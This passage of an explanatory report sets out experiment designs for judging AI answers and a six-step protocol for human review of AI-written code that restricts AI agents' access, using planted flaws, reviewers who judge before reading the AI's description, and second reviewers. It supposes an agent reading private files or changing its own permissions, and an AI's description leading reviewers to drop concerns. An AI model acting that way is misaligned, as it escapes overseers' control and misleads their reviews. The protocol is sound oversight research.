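| Randomly assign raters to see originals or rewrites | Standard experimental method |
| Ask how likely the checked claim is to be right, before showing the answers | Apparently untested on AI answers |
| Show both answers together at 600 words a minute | Pace tested in the laboratory, but not its effect on accuracy |
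| Ask for an overall vote and any important omissions | Voting widely used, combination untested |
| Vary delivery at random in 10% of comparisons | Similar random draw analyzed on compar:IA |

Raters who judge a claim before seeing the answer can't show whether rewriting the answer improves their judgment, so a separate group should read either an original or a rewrite first and then judge its claim. If 400 of the 2,000 claims are wrong and each version of every answer gets a rating, the city can measure the difference in AUC to within about 0.04. A rise from 0.62 with the originals to 0.70 with the rewrites would be good evidence that the original style had misled people. If average ratings fell but the AUC stayed at 0.62, the rewrites would have made raters more critical but no better at telling correct claims from wrong ones.

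A delivery audit on 10% of 1,000 comparisons would have about 50 votes in each half, enough to detect only a very large effect. The city could repeat comparisons with different raters or accept that it can't rule out a smaller effect.

If one model wins with the originals but not with the rewrites, its lead came from presentation. The city might still choose that model if residents understand its answers better, which the city could test by asking residents what they would do next.

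### A protocol for a safety review

Suppose a company uses AI to write code that limits what its AI agents can access. A mistake could let an agent read private files or change its own permissions. The company could organize the review as follows:

1. Plant realistic flaws in a separate copy of the code, along with changes that experts have confirmed are sound. Someone other than the reviewers keeps the list, and the software blocks every planted change from release. Studies of AI reliance often use known errors, but whether planting them makes safety reviewers more careful is untested.
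2. Have reviewers read the code and run tests before they see the AI's description of the change. They record the chance of a serious flaw and decide whether to approve it. Answering first has been tested on laypeople choosing ingredients, not on safety reviewers.
3. Show the AI's description and ask which assumptions the change depends on. Such questions have been tested on AI plans for writing tasks.
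4. For a random half of the changes, add a critique from another model in a fixed format. This step is untested.
5. Record the final decision without overwriting the first. If a reviewer drops a serious concern after reading the AI's description or critique, a second reviewer checks the change without seeing either. This step is also untested.
6. After each batch, tell reviewers which planted flaws they missed and which sound changes they rejected. People can learn from feedback in the laboratory, but it is uncertain how well that would carry over to rare flaws in code.

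The sample-size formula from the audit also applies to planted flaws. To detect a rise in the share of flaws caught from 70% to 90%, the company needs about 60 planted flaws with the critique and 60 without. It should compare the two halves on the AUC of reviewers' final estimates and on how many flawed and sound changes reviewers approved. If the critique helps reviewers catch more flaws only because they reject more of everything, the company could get the same result with less effort by blocking changes at a lower estimated chance of a flaw.
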